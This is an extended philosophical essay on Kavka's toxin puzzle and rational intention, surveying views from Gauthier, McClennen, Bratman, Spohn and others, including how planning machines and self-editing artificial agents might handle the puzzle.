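Someone might connect the two by saying that a person who forms the intention makes a promise to herself. Levy replies that this promise is at most a practical commitment, not a moral one, because she made it purely for gain and hurts nobody by dropping it. It was meant only to serve her interests, which in the afternoon favour refusing to drink.

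Gauthier needs an argument, beyond a promise to oneself, for judging an act by the course of action it belongs to. Levy accepts that intending to drink and then drinking is a better course than doing neither, but he says this doesn't settle whether drinking is better than refusing. Gauthier calls the whole course rational because its outcome beats the alternative. By parity, Levy argues, we should judge the drinking by its outcome too, and that is worse than the outcome of refusing. He concludes that a rational course of action can include an irrational act, which he calls "rational irrationality". He finds no argument in Gauthier for judging the act by the course instead, and he adds that the benefits of accepting such a principle wouldn't show that it was true.

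This is too harsh on Gauthier, who does argue for the principle when he denies that acts have their own standard, as beliefs have truth. But his argument persuades only people who already think that a theory of rationality is defective if following it costs them money. Levy doesn't think that, and his own case rests on a presumption that acts and courses of action should meet the same kind of test. He shows only that Gauthier hasn't proved drinking rational, not that drinking is irrational.

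McClennen's machine would pay out whether Gauthier or Levy is right. A person who found Gauthier convincing, and who would act on that conviction in the afternoon, would have both the intention and the capacity to follow through. If Levy is right, that person would be making a mistake, but it would earn her a lot of money.

Mele (1996), in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, criticises Gauthier and McClennen together, focusing on the connection between rationally forming an intention and rationally acting on it. His earlier example of Ted, who will swallow the toxin whatever he does, shows that the rationality of forming the intention need not settle whether drinking is rational. Gauthier could reply that Ted's drinking passes Gauthier's test, since Ted ends up richer than if he had never intended to drink. But Mele doesn't need the test to explain how Ted wins the money.

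Parfit (2001) attacks the idea that past benefits can make it rational to act on a disposition now. He imagines that he has become someone who ignores threats, and that he knows this disposition has already saved his life. Now someone threatens to blow him up unless he hands over a coconut. Even if the disposition kills him today, it has done him more good than harm. Parfit argues that on Gauthier's view he should therefore keep the coconut and be blown to pieces.

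The toxin case has the same structure with lower stakes. If the illness were as bad as losing $999,000, Gauthier's test would still favour drinking, because the drinker would be $1,000 better off than if she had never received the offer. Parfit grants that such a view has some appeal for promises, where people have gained from being trusted. The toxin drinker has gained in a similar way, but she has promised nobody anything, and nobody will be let down if she pours the toxin away.

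### Why not change the intention after breakfast?

MacIntosh thinks Gauthier's theory doesn't even recommend drinking. The best intention to have at midnight is to drink, but at 10 a.m., when the money is in the account, the best intention is to refuse. If people should adopt whichever intentions make their lives go best, they should switch. Anyone who can foresee at midnight that they will switch is back in Kavka's predicament. MacIntosh calls this the reversion problem and raises it against both of Gauthier's theories, although his examples concern threats and promises to cooperate.

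Gauthier replied, in correspondence with MacIntosh, that a person whose commitments would revert doesn't have the most advantageous style of deliberation, because others would know that her commitments were empty. MacIntosh agrees but doubts that Gauthier has described a style that avoids this problem. Gauthier could argue that his rule that later choices must be compatible with earlier commitments covers the choice to drop an intention. But the drinker would need some motive for following the rule at 10 a.m., when she still wants exactly what she wanted at midnight, money and no illness.

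MacIntosh also argues that Gauthier's later theory contradicts itself. His example is nuclear deterrence, in which a leader can probably prevent an attack only by sincerely intending a retaliation that would merely add to the harm. This intention is irrational under Gauthier's later theory. Suppose the leader could arrange to be brainwashed into having it. The theory then implies both that she ought to arrange it, because otherwise her country will be attacked, and that she ought not to, because the resulting intention would be irrational. MacIntosh concludes that no one could follow the theory in this situation.

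He makes the same charge against every theory that requires people to do what serves their desires but forbids useful intentions to act against those desires. The from-now-on standard has the same problem in the toxin case, because by that standard people would benefit from bringing about an intention that they can't rationally form.

Levy's "rational irrationality" suggests a reply to the charge. One can hold that the leader should have herself brainwashed and also that the resulting intention will be irrational, because the first judgement is about arranging to have the intention and the second is about the intention itself. The two conflict only if it is always wrong to bring about an irrational intention in oneself, and Parfit's story of the man who takes a drug to defeat a robber gives us reason to doubt that. So the charge is weaker than the reversion problem, which doesn't depend on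 any such principle.

MacIntosh's own remedy is to change your desires. He thinks that when being committed to an act would serve your present desires but doing it would go against them, you should replace them with desires that the act would satisfy. In the toxin puzzle, you would come to prefer drinking to refusing in cases where you have been paid for intending to drink. The change serves your old desires at midnight because it lets you get the million, and drinking the next afternoon serves your new ones. You then have no reason to switch back, because that would stop you from getting what you now want.

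MacIntosh argues that this needs no hypnotist, because a fully rational person's desires would change by themselves, much as her beliefs change when she sees new evidence. This is a strong claim about people, since few could start wanting a stomach ache because wanting one would be profitable. He acknowledges that many philosophers will call such a change bad faith, but argues that their view leads to contradictions. Under Mele's condition C, the change would also forfeit the prize, because the billionaire pays only people who are convinced that they will have no reason to drink.

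### Ann's second beer

Resolute choice seems much more attractive when the alternative is giving in to temptation. In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (2009, first published in 1998), Bratman looks for a view that favours sticking to one's plan in such cases without having to favour drinking the toxin.

His example, which Alberts relates in *Bratman on Intending*, is Ann, who enjoys fine beer with dinner and a good book afterwards, but can't concentrate on the book if she has more than one beer. Before dinner she prefers one beer and the book. After the first beer she prefers a second, and she knows that this preference will be gone by the end of the meal. A resolute chooser in Ann's position could settle on one beer and would stop after it, whereas a sophisticated chooser, who plans only what she will want to do when the time comes, couldn't settle on one.

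Bratman thinks Ann should stop after one beer, as she planned, because she will later be glad if she sticks to her plan and will regret it if she doesn't. This *no-regret condition* gives her a reason to follow through even while she would rather have another beer. The agent in the toxin puzzle has no such reason, because she won't later regret refusing the toxin and may well regret drinking it.

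Ann prefers a second beer only briefly, and afterwards she agrees with her earlier self, whereas the toxin drinker never prefers illness to health. A person who failed the midnight test might regret being someone who would refuse the toxin, but drinking it in the afternoon wouldn't get her the money.

Bratman's condition therefore keeps much of the appeal of resolute choice, but it doesn't help anyone win the prize. Alberts reads Bratman as saying that a rational agent should form the intention, collect the money and then refuse to drink. Alberts objects, on much the same grounds as Mele, that an agent who foresees the refusal can't intend to drink. The objection is sound, but it may not apply to Bratman. Levy takes him to be sympathetic to Kavka's argument, and Fumagalli counts him among those who deny that one can rationally form the intention. Their reading fits better with a principle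 that Alberts himself finds in the essay, which is that a rational agent who plans an act shouldn't suppose that she won't do it when the expected circumstances arise. An agent who satisfies both this principle and the no-regret condition gets no money from the billionaire.

### How much control the agent has

Fumagalli agrees with Gauthier and McClennen that we should assess an intention by the whole-plan standard. But he thinks some rational agents can form the intention to drink and others cannot, depending on how much control they have over forming and revising their intentions.

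Fumagalli argues against those who rely on the from-now-on standard by replacing the toxin with a payment. The billionaire gives you a million dollars if you intend tonight to hand back one dollar after you receive it. Handing it back will gain you nothing, so by the from-now-on standard you can't rationally intend to do it, and you miss out on $999,999 for the sake of a dollar. Fumagalli considers this absurd. If you object that nobody cares about a dollar, he raises the repayment until it is just large enough to matter to you.

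The example makes Gauthier's complaint vivid, but a determined opponent can accept the result. If the sum matters to you at all, you have a reason to keep it and none to return it. The example may be persuasive largely because most of us would return a dollar out of decency. Fumagalli says that one can adjust the sum to allow for such motives too, but then we can be less sure that forming the intention would be easy.

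He has another argument for people who doubt that they could form the intention. Suppose you think you have one chance in a thousand of succeeding. With $990,000 at stake, an attempt is worth $990 on average, so you should try if trying costs you less than that. A large enough prize would justify trying even with a tiny chance. This shows that it can be rational to *try* to form the intention. Kavka could agree, since his story ends with you trying.

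Fumagalli emphasizes control, but an artificial agent doesn't gain an advantage in the toxin puzzle just by being able to edit its own plans. It can add "drink the toxin" to its list a minute before midnight, but it can also delete the entry a minute after the money arrives. If it expects to delete the entry, it is no better able than a human to form the intention to drink.

The agent could give up some of its power, for example by removing the routine that would let it review this entry. That resembles spending the night on Gauthier's couch, and it would leave the agent on a kind of autopilot that may not amount to an intention.

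Under MacIntosh's remedy, the agent would edit its goals instead of locking the entry, so that it wanted to drink whenever someone had paid it for intending to. Few people can change their desires at will, but this agent might need only one more edit. In the afternoon it could reconsider its plan as often as it liked and still find drinking the better option. It would also have no reason to restore its old goals before drinking, since that would be a loss by its new goals.

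A resolute agent would need neither edit. It would keep its old goals and its power to delete the entry, and it would drink because it judges the act by the plan that was best at midnight. If Gauthier is right about such agents, it would not even consider deletion unless it found that the commitment had left it worse off than making none. At midnight its list would look just like that of an agent that was going to delete the entry after breakfast. McClennen's machine would have to examine how each agent decides when to edit its plans to tell them apart.

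## Spohn's cerebroscope: one early decision behind both the reading and the act

McClennen and Gauthier defend drinking the toxin by rejecting the from-now-on standard. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn defends it while keeping CDT, which normally favours refusing. He argues in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012) that the usual description of the puzzle leaves out one of the causes, the decision to drink, and that CDT favours drinking once we include it.

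In Spohn's version, a scientist asks you one evening to form the intention to drink a glass of toxin at noon the next day, which will make you feel awful for a few hours. A device called a cerebroscope checks whether you have formed the intention by midnight. If you have, you get $10,000 whatever you do at noon. The dollar value of avoiding the illness, c, has to be less than this smaller prize, so suppose that c is now $500.

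### The graph without the decision

Spohn draws the situation as a graph, with an arrow from each variable to whatever it directly influences. Four variables seem to matter: whether you drink, how you feel afterwards, what the cerebroscope reads and whether you get the reward.

- drinking → how you feel
- reading → reward

Nothing connects the two lines. On Spohn's account of CDT, if your act can't influence something, you should assign it the same probability whichever act you are considering. If p is your probability that the reading is positive, drinking is worth p × $10,000 − $500 and refusing is worth p × $10,000. Refusing is therefore worth $500 more, whatever p is.

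If there were an extra arrow from drinking to the reading, drinking would be worth $9,500 and refusing nothing, so everyone would agree that you should drink. But the reading happens at midnight and the drinking at noon the next day, so the extra arrow seems to stand for causation backwards in time, which Spohn rules out as absurd.

### The graph with the decision

Spohn complains that most writers use "decision" for the act itself and so overlook the state of mind that causes it. He gives that state its own node in the graph. The state includes the agent's beliefs and desires and the intention they lead to.

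If you don't decide until you are standing in front of the glass, your decision comes too late to influence the reading. It affects only whether you drink and how you feel, so you should decide to refuse. If you decide before midnight, the cerebroscope picks up your decision, which now has two effects:

- decision → drinking → how you feel
- decision → reading → reward

Every arrow in the causal diagram runs forward in time and represents an ordinary cause. Deciding to drink is worth $9,500 and deciding not to is worth $0, so you decide to drink. At noon you drink the toxin without deliberating again.

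Spohn uses this larger graph to explain the puzzling arrow from the drinking to the reading. Two effects of a common cause remain correlated even if the graph leaves the cause out. For example, falling air pressure lowers a barometer and brings rain, so the barometer and the rain are correlated even if we ignore the pressure. When Spohn removes a common cause from a graph, he usually records the correlation with an arrow from the earlier effect to the later one, which here would run from the reading to the drinking. But in a graph meant for making a choice, he also deletes every arrow into the act, because the agent is supposed to settle the act herself. That would erase the correlation, so he draws the arrow from the drinking to the reading instead. He calls it a "shadow arrow", a trace of the omitted decision.

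He defends this step by arguing that the arrow would have survived if the side effect had come after the act, and that the timing of a side effect shouldn't matter. An orthodox follower of CDT will reply that the correlation *ought* to disappear, since someone choosing at noon can do nothing about a reading taken at midnight. That is true of someone who chooses at noon, but on Spohn's account the person who wins the money has already chosen by then. His argument therefore depends much more on when the decision happens than on how we draw the arrow.

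### Why Spohn calls this causal decision theory

The shadow arrow makes Spohn seem to follow *evidential* decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. He denies following it and explains the difference with three stories about smoking.

In a familiar story, smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. Spohn agrees with CDT that you may as well smoke if you want to, because abstaining won't remove the gene. In his own variant, the desire to smoke causes cancer directly, not through smoking. He thinks a rational person who knew this wouldn't have the desire and so wouldn't smoke. For Spohn, a correlation between an act and something it doesn't cause matters only when the agent's own decision, or the desire behind it, causes both.

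The last story supports Spohn less than he supposes. A smoker who learned that her desire was giving her cancer would have an excellent reason to get rid of it, but she might go on wanting a cigarette. Spohn assumes that a rational person's desires would change accordingly, much as MacIntosh does when he says that a rational toxin drinker would come to prefer drinking. We have more control over our decisions than over our desires, but Kavka's point was that we can't decide to do something just because having decided would benefit us.

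Spohn says that his whole argument depends on the possibility that decisions have effects other than the acts they lead to. That premise is secure. In *Application for a Koselleck Projekt*, a research proposal, he observes that our states of mind affect the natural world almost entirely through what we do, but affect other people through our words, faces and gestures as well. He suggests that to commit yourself is to let others see that you have already made up your mind. A cerebroscope would detect decisions more thoroughly than a good judge of character does.

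### What being decided includes

To be decided in Spohn's demanding sense, you must intend to keep to your decision until the time comes and refuse to reconsider it, without even entertaining the thought that you might. In an earlier article, from 2003, Spohn says that you don't have the intention if you merely hope that your body will reject the toxin against your will, so you would rightly be denied the money on the basis of the cerebroscope's reading.

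You may still fail to drink the toxin, either because you lose your nerve when you smell it or because you gag and spit it out. Spohn thinks you should still get the reward, even if the scientist foresaw the failure. But you might well fail McClennen's test of capacity.

A decision can also lapse. Spohn imagines a woman who promises to marry her fiancé and honestly intends to, but two weeks later has good reasons not to. An observer can say that she decided twice about the same wedding. But she couldn't have seen it that way when she made the promise, because if she had expected to decide again, she wouldn't yet have decided. Kavka's contract also allows for such lapses.

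Spohn's graph for the toxin puzzle contains only one decision, so he can apply the ordinary rule of maximising expected utility. He admitted in 2012 that he knew of no adequate rule for agents who foresee several decisions. Spohn (2025), in *Reflective choice*, proposes one, arguing that sophisticated choice isn't adequate in general. Such a rule matters here because when to decide is itself a matter of decision, according to the University of Konstanz page on his project. Someone who can settle the question tonight or leave it until noon faces more than the single decision in the graph. If she can settle it tonight, doing so is better, because it is worth $9,500 and waiting is worth $0.

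### The same graph for Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, you can take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that you would take only that one, and nothing if she predicted that you would take both. Followers of CDT usually take both, since the contents are already fixed and the transparent box adds $1,000 either way. Spohn had been what he calls an ardent "two-boxer" since 1976.

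Spohn now thinks Newcomb's problem has the same structure as the toxin puzzle. If you decide early enough to influence the prediction, your decision causes both the prediction and what you do in front of the boxes. Deciding to take one box then gets you the million and also leads you to take one box.

People in Newcomb's problem usually hear about the boxes only after the prediction, so they seem unable to decide in time. Spohn replies that you may have been committed to taking one box all along and discover this when you deliberate, just as you believed there were no wild polar bears in Africa before anyone asked. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account of Newcomb's problem, but insists that it is the only weak part and that his account of the toxin puzzle doesn't share it.

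The comparison with belief gives Spohn only limited support. What you already knew about polar bears and Africa was enough to settle the answer, but it is less obvious what would have settled your choice between the boxes. Spohn says you were committed simply by being rational, but a two-boxer could equally say that being rational committed you to taking both.

Schwarz raises another problem in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*. He reads Spohn as recommending that we bind ourselves to taking one box even if we have no idea whether we will ever face the choice. Schwarz imagines a demon who offers two boxes but puts the million in the opaque one only if you are the sort of person who would take *both* in Newcomb's original problem. Everyone should take both of the demon's boxes, which gives $1,000 to people committed to one-boxing in the original problem and $1,001,000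 to committed two-boxers. Unless we know which of these situations is more likely, we can't say which commitment pays better. A commenter on the post replies that people who reward trustworthiness are common and such demons are rare, which is plausible but depends on what the world is like. The toxin drinker doesn't need to estimate how likely each situation is, because she hears the offer before midnight.

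MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, reach a similar result by giving the agent's decision rule its own place in the graph. Both the agent's choice and the predictor's forecast depend on this rule. An agent that considers the causal effects of its choice takes both boxes, while one that considers the causal effects of its rule takes only one. MacDermott and colleagues expect artificial agents to face such situations more often than people do, since others can copy or inspect an AI system's code or weights.

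### A model that keeps both choices

Spohn has one decision where most people see two. Van Hees and Roy (2007) keep both decisions in their model in *Intentions, Decisions and Rationality*. They find that standard decision theory needs two extensions to describe the puzzle.

Standard decision theory represents a problem as a tree of choices and chance events, with a payoff at the end of each path. An intention is just a plan to take certain branches, so it affects the payoff only through the acts it leads to. Van Hees and Roy test this on an example of Bratman's. One bomber attacks in order to kill the children in a school. Another attacks a munitions factory, knowing that the bombs will also kill the children next door. Both drop their bombs and the same children die, but a court might prosecute only the bomber who meant to kill them.

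To capture the difference, van Hees and Roy start the tree with a chance event that determines whether the children are at school. The murderous bomber plans to attack only if they are, and the other plans to attack either way. The payoff can now depend on the agent's plan as well as the path taken. So two bombers who do the same thing can get different payoffs because they would have acted differently if the school had been empty.

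This extension isn't enough for the toxin puzzle, because the agents in the model start with their intentions already formed. Van Hees and Roy therefore make forming an intention a move in the tree. The outcomes are the same as in Kavka's offer, except that nobody offers you the toxin unless you have formed the intention.

They impose two requirements on an ideal planner, and no plan meets both. She must intend the plan with the highest payoff, which is to form the intention to drink the toxin and then not drink it. But any plan of hers that includes forming an intention to do something must also include doing it.

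Van Hees and Roy prove that the conflict can arise in any decision tree where an agent can form an intention to do A and later choose between A and B. If forming the intention and then doing B has a payoff of 1, and everything else has a payoff of 0, the best plan includes doing B, but consistency with the intention requires doing A.

They don't say which requirement to give up. Their model also lets the agent form the intention as freely as she might press a button, which Kavka doubts is possible. The proof therefore shows that planning to intend and then refuse is inconsistent, but not whether anyone could form the intention. Spohn avoids the conflict by leaving out the choice at noon. If you choose this evening between being decided to drink and being decided not to, an ordinary tree with payoffs of $9,500 and $0 is enough, without either extension. But he then has to explain why the choice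 at noon is missing.

### Can anyone decide so early?

Spohn supports the claim that we can decide early by pointing out that people go to bed with a plan and carry it out the next morning, or choose a holiday months in advance. But people usually still want their holiday when the time comes, whereas a toxin drinker knows the evening before that dropping her plan at noon would save her $500.

Elsewhere in the article, Spohn describes looking for his lost glasses. The best policy would be to search the place where he left them, whether that's the office or the fridge, but he can't follow it because he doesn't know which it is. He concludes that a policy can be the best one without being available to the agent. The same may be true of deciding by midnight and never looking back. Spohn shows that this would be best, but not that ordinary people can do it.

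LessWrong readers argued about this under the post *Reflexive decision theory is an unsolved problem*, which concerns theories that let agents use information about their own future decisions when deciding. One commenter objects that Spohn gives no argument that you can commit yourself in advance. The commenter says that when the time comes, you still have to ask whether to follow through, and your earlier commitment is only a suggestion, like advice from a close friend. Another replies that they often do things because they decided to earlier, whatever they feel at the time. The first commenter points to people who sincerely resolve to do the dishes tomorrow and then don't, and adds that the toxin puzzle is harder still, because there reasoning, rather than laziness, leads you not to follow through.

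The doubter is right that the toxin case is harder, because the drinker can foresee a good reason to reopen the question at noon. But the doubter is wrong to assume that it must come up again then. Many people settle something in the evening and never reopen it, even though nobody stops them.

Another reply in the exchange is that commitment is easy to program. The commenter sketches a program that checks its memory for a stored decision about its current situation and carries out that decision if it finds one. Otherwise it works out what to do in the usual way. The doubter grants that an AI might be able to commit itself like this, but says the objection was about humans.

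The sketch doesn't explain how the decision gets into the memory, but CDT can. Storing "drink" at midnight would cause a positive reading and then the drinking, for a total of $9,500, while storing nothing would bring in $0. So the program stores "drink". It also has to consult its memory before changing it, or it would delete the entry as soon as it had secured the money.

A program built in this way would certainly drink, but it is less certain that it would have decided to drink in Spohn's sense. Schwarz says that agents who bind themselves turn their future selves into automata that carry out a plan without deciding anything. Spohn could accept that this is what happens at noon, since he places the only decision before midnight. But his drinker refuses to reconsider, whereas the program cannot, so it may be on the kind of autopilot that Rudy-Hiller doesn't count as an intention.

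The commenter who appealed to experience also argues that the puzzle itself is inconsistent and so proves nothing. In their view, the scanner can work only if your future decision is already settled at midnight, but the argument against drinking depends on its still being open. They compare the puzzle to Russell's paradox in early set theory, which mathematicians escaped by restricting which sets one may form.

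This is too hasty as a criticism of Kavka's scanner, which detects what you intend at midnight and doesn't have to predict what you will do. Someone who later changes their mind, or who physically can't swallow the toxin, can still be paid. The argument against drinking relies on your refusal being foreseeable at midnight, so it doesn't require an unsettled future either. You may be free to reconsider and still be quite predictable.

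The objection does work against a machine that pays if and only if you will actually drink, if you can check your bank account first. Suppose you will drink if the money hasn't arrived and refuse if it has. If the machine predicts that you will drink, you get the money and refuse. If it predicts that you will refuse, you get nothing and drink. The prediction is wrong either way, so no such machine could predict your choice accurately.

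MacDermott and colleagues discuss the same loop in a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. They solve it by having the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing a particular thing, such as a full box. In the toxin case, the machine would forecast whether you would drink after seeing the money in your account. You wouldn't, so it doesn't pay. If you then drink the toxin at noon out of spite, the forecast still isn't wrong, because it was only about what you would do after seeing the money. Spohn's 2003 version avoids the loop more simply, because the money moves shortly after midnight but you can't find out by noon whether it has arrived.

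## Bratman's designer: building follow-through into a planning machine

The idea of a program that carries out its own stored decisions predates the LessWrong exchange. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) turned Bratman's account of intention into a high-level design for a planning machine whose plans limit how much further reasoning it has to do. In 1992, in *Minds and Machines*, Bratman asked how firmly an agent should stick to its plans. He used McClennen's version of the toxin puzzle to suggest that the answer might be different for a machine than for a person. Two replies in the same journal rejected this suggestion.

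### Theatre tickets

Bratman imagines that he has decided to go to the theatre rather than a piano concert. When he arrives, the tickets cost more than he expected, though he has enough money. Or he learns on the way that he could hear a string quartet instead. He asks whether he should reconsider in either case.

If he learned that the performance was cancelled, he would have to reconsider, because he can't rationally intend to do what he believes he can't do. If he learned that the play was even better than he had thought, he would have no need to reconsider. It is less clear whether the ticket price or the string quartet should make him reconsider, because they weaken the case for his plan without making the plan impossible.

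Reconsidering takes time, and he may have arranged the rest of his evening around the play. Suppose the quartet would be worth $15 more to him than the play, but thinking it over and rearranging his evening would cost him $20. He does better not to reconsider, even though he would change his mind if he did.

He can't work this out every time, since that would use up the time he is trying to save. People rely instead on habits, which Bratman defends by their long-run benefits. One benefit is being known as reliable, since people will go further out of their way to meet you for lunch if they know you rarely cancel. Bratman concludes that if it was reasonable to form an intention, and a reasonable habit has kept you from reopening it, it is reasonable to act on it, even if thinking again would have led you to do something else.

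### Six positions

Bratman places this view among six positions on how stable an intention should be:

1. An intention is like an interim report on what seems best, so it is only as stable as the reasons for the intended act. Bratman finds this view in Donald Davidson.
2. An intention is somewhat more stable than that, but only because reconsidering is costly.
3. Habits that save these costs can make it reasonable to keep an intention, except when dropping it would obviously be worth the trouble.
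4. The same exception applies, but the habits also get credit for helping people coordinate. This is Bratman's own view.
5. The habits get the same credit, and there is no exception. An agent with a good enough habit should follow it even when dropping the plan would obviously be better. Bratman attributes this view to McClennen.
6. Intentions are stable because of what they are, whatever the benefits. Bratman thinks Michael Robins may hold this view.

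Bratman calls his own position *restricted* and McClennen's *unrestricted*. The two views agree about the theatre and lunch, where it is seldom obvious that one should drop the plan, but they disagree about the toxin. In the afternoon, it is obvious that you would do better from then on by refusing. On the restricted view, you should therefore reconsider, and you will then refuse. On the unrestricted view, you should drink, because sticking to such plans is a good habit that wins you the million.

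Bratman built his scheme for surprises such as the ticket price, so the toxin case fits it awkwardly. The drinker knew at midnight exactly how things would look in the afternoon, and Bratman himself says that people should normally not reconsider when nothing has changed. McClennen thinks this presumption covers the toxin case. Bratman replies that the case is special because the drinker's reasons for forming the intention were never reasons for drinking. That describes the puzzle fairly but doesn't explain why the presumption should lapse. His explanation relies on an objection from moral philosophy.

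### Smart's sailors

The objection comes from Smart (1956), in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*. An extreme utilitarian, in Smart's terms, judges each act by its consequences and treats moral rules as rules of thumb. A restricted utilitarian judges acts by rules and judges only the rules by their consequences. (Confusingly, it is Bratman's *unrestricted* view that most resembles the restricted utilitarian's.)

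Smart imagines that the sun, moon and planets are slightly irregular, so that a nautical almanac gives a ship's position correctly in only 99% of cases. A long calculation from the original data would always give the right answer. Sailors who have no time for the calculation should trust the almanac. But if a sailor has done the calculation and is sure of it, it would be absurd to steer by an almanac that disagrees. Smart calls obeying a rule here "superstitious rule-worship". He says the same of keeping a promise to a friend dying on a desert island to give the friend's fortune to a jockey club, when nobody else knows of the promise and a hospital would do more good with the money.

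Bratman sees that his own view could lead to something similar. He is concerned with *reflective* agents, who want to justify both the habits they accept and the particular things they do. Such an agent accepts a habit because of its results. If she then sees that following it now will have worse results than breaking it, she needs to explain why results matter for the habit but not for the act.

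Bratman's way out is to put an exception into his theory. If it is obvious to you that dropping a plan would be worth it, the theory requires you to reconsider, whatever your habits are, unless you have a special reason to distrust your own judgement. He could instead have accepted only habits that include an exception for obvious cases, but he can't be sure that the best habits do. In the toxin puzzle, a habit with the exception earns you $0 from the billionaire, while a habit without it earns you $990,000.

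The sailor's almanac is useful because following it usually gives the right answer, so a sailor loses nothing by adding the exception "unless you have done the calculation". The toxin drinker, by contrast, never earns money by following the habit of drinking. All the benefit comes from being someone who will follow it, and adding the exception destroys that benefit. A defender of drinking can therefore say that Smart's advice improves the sailor's rule but would make the drinker's useless. Smart could answer that this only makes the drinker's obedience stranger, since the sailor's rule at least usually gives the ship's correct position.

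Smart's objection makes it hard for a reflective agent to explain why she drinks the toxin, but it doesn't show that she would be better off as the kind of agent who refuses. Bratman accepts that she may be worse off, because he thinks a theory for reflective agents shouldn't require them to act against what they can plainly see.

### What a designer can do

Bratman conjectures that someone designing a machine can compare general strategies for reconsidering plans, choose one that is close to the best in the long run and build it into the machine. The designer doesn't have to defend the machine's individual acts, because, as he puts it, "We are just designing the system at the upper level". If McClennen is right that resolute choice works better in some range of cases, the designer can build it in for those cases. Bratman doesn't say that the best design would certainly be resolute. It might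 include an escape clause, but only if machines with the clause did better.

The 1988 design shows where such a choice would go. Cariani explains in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* that the machine filters out options that conflict with its existing plans, so that it doesn't waste time considering them. A separate component, the *filter override*, can let such an option back in. The machine then deliberates about it and may or may not change its plan. The override has to use less computation than deliberation, or the machine might as well deliberate about everything.

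In one early implementation, Pollack and Marc Ringuette gave the override a simple numerical test. It let an option back in if

value of the alternative − value of the current goal > v,

where v is a threshold that the designer chooses. Suppose a machine has adopted the plan to drink, and that drinking would do it $10,000 worth of damage. In the afternoon, refusing is better than drinking by $10,000. If v is $5,000, the override lets the option of refusing back in, the machine considers it and refuses. If v is $20,000, the machine never considers refusing, and it drinks. It would still refuse a poison that turned out to do $50,000 worth of damage. McClennen's reader could learn all this at midnight by looking up one number.

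A high threshold also makes the machine ignore better alternatives to its other plans. Suppose raising v to $20,000 costs the machine $3,000 in missed opportunities in an average year. The higher threshold is worth having only if the chance of receiving the billionaire's offer in a given year is more than $3,000/$990,000, or about 0.3%. A designer could avoid most of this cost by using the high threshold only for plans the machine adopts in order to be paid for having them.

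Researchers have compared such strategies in simulations, though not for offers like Kavka's. Cariani describes experiments by David Kinny and Michael Georgeff in Tileworld, a grid on which an agent earns points by pushing tiles into holes that appear and disappear. Some agents reconsidered at every tick, some at longer intervals, and some only after finishing what they were doing. Those that finished before reconsidering did best when the grid changed slowly, because they wasted no time deliberating, while those that reconsidered at every tick did best when it changed very fast.

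These results support Bratman's idea that a designer can settle how stubborn a machine should be by testing it. They have little bearing on the toxin puzzle, because an agent in Tileworld scores only for what it does, not for what it intends. Stubbornness helps there because it saves time. A machine that could deliberate instantly would have no use for a filter in Tileworld, but it would still need to be resolute, or something like it, to win the billionaire's prize.

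### Two replies

George Smith (1992), in *Strategies, scheduling effects, and the stability of intentions*, argues that much of the stability of intentions is a by-product of scheduling, rather than of habits that reflection could override. Reasoning always takes time and resources, so any real system, human or machine, has to spread it out over time and can't keep every question open at once. Smith adds that reflection can't override all the rules that govern a reasoner's practical thinking. He concludes that the supposed human ability to evaluate one's own reasoning is no basis for treating human and artificial reasoners differently.

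Scheduling does little to help anyone win the toxin prize, because the drinker has all morning to think and needs only about a second to notice that the money has already arrived. Smith's point about the limits of reflection is more relevant. If some of a person's habits are beyond the reach of her own criticism, she is in those respects like the machine whose threshold was fixed in advance, and Bratman's restriction would require something she can't do. But Bratman's argument doesn't depend on a distinction between humans and machines. He distinguishes a theory that a reflective agent can endorse from a specification for an efficient system, and a machine might be a reflective agent too.

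Laura DeHelian and Edward McClennen (1993), in *Planning and the Stability of Intention: A Comment*, deny that McClennen argued for the unrestricted view and say that his book defends a different approach, which, like Bratman's restriction, reduces Smart's problem. They see nothing in Bratman's central account of plans and intentions to prevent him from adopting it, and they think it gives no reason to apply separate standards to artificial and human intelligence.

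McClennen requires that both the earlier and the later self can expect to benefit from a policy of sticking to the plan. Bratman leaves this condition out of the unrestricted view and mentions it only in a note. The condition makes drinking the toxin look less like rule-worship, because the policy has also benefited the person deciding whether to drink.

The condition reduces Smart's problem without removing it, because the drinker can agree that she has benefited from the policy and still ask what she would gain by following it now. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, Bratman (2017) makes a related objection to McClennen's idea of a fair bargain between a person's earlier and later selves. Each party to a bargain must be able to respond to the other, but the earlier self is no longer around when the later one decides whether to keep the bargain.

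### A machine that reads its own design

Bratman's conjecture is harder to accept for a machine that can examine its own settings. Suppose that in the afternoon such a machine reads in its documentation that the designer set v at $20,000 because machines with that setting win toxin prizes. It can also see that the prize is already in its account. Why should it leave the setting alone?

If the machine can change v and judges acts by the from-now-on standard, it will lower v and refuse to drink, so it loses the prize, just like a planner that will delete its plan after breakfast. Smart's objection is now part of the machine's own reasoning, and the designer has failed even by their own test of whether the machine does well.

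The designer could let the machine think about its settings but not change them. It would then drink the toxin while judging that it ought to refuse. McClennen's reader might well pay, since the machine has the plan and will act on it. But Bratman now holds that rational planning involves supposing, at least implicitly, that carrying out the plan will be rationally permissible when the time comes. This machine can foresee that it will judge otherwise, so by that norm it isn't planning rationally. Bratman also says that Ulysses, tied to the mast, manages himself over time but doesn't govern himself. A machine with a locked threshold is in much the same position.

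Bratman's exception for people with reason to distrust their own judgement seems to offer the designer another method. Smart makes a similar exception for sailors who often make mistakes in long calculations. Suppose the machine thinks there is a probability q that it has misunderstood the offer and will lose the million unless it drinks. Refusing to drink avoids $10,000 in damage but loses $1,000,000 × q on average, so drinking is better, even by the from-now-on standard, if q is more than 1%. In general, q has to be more than c/M, the damage divided by the prize, so a small doubt is enough when the prize is large.

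This method wins the money by changing the problem, as forgetting the terms of the offer would. Real machines may have good reason for such doubts, but in that case they have an ordinary reason to drink the toxin.

A resolute machine could read its documentation, agree with it and drink the toxin. But it would still have to explain to Smart why consequences count for plans and not for single acts. Its explanation would have to be Gauthier's, McClennen's or, when the intention reader runs the machine's own program, the one that functional decision theory (FDT) offers.

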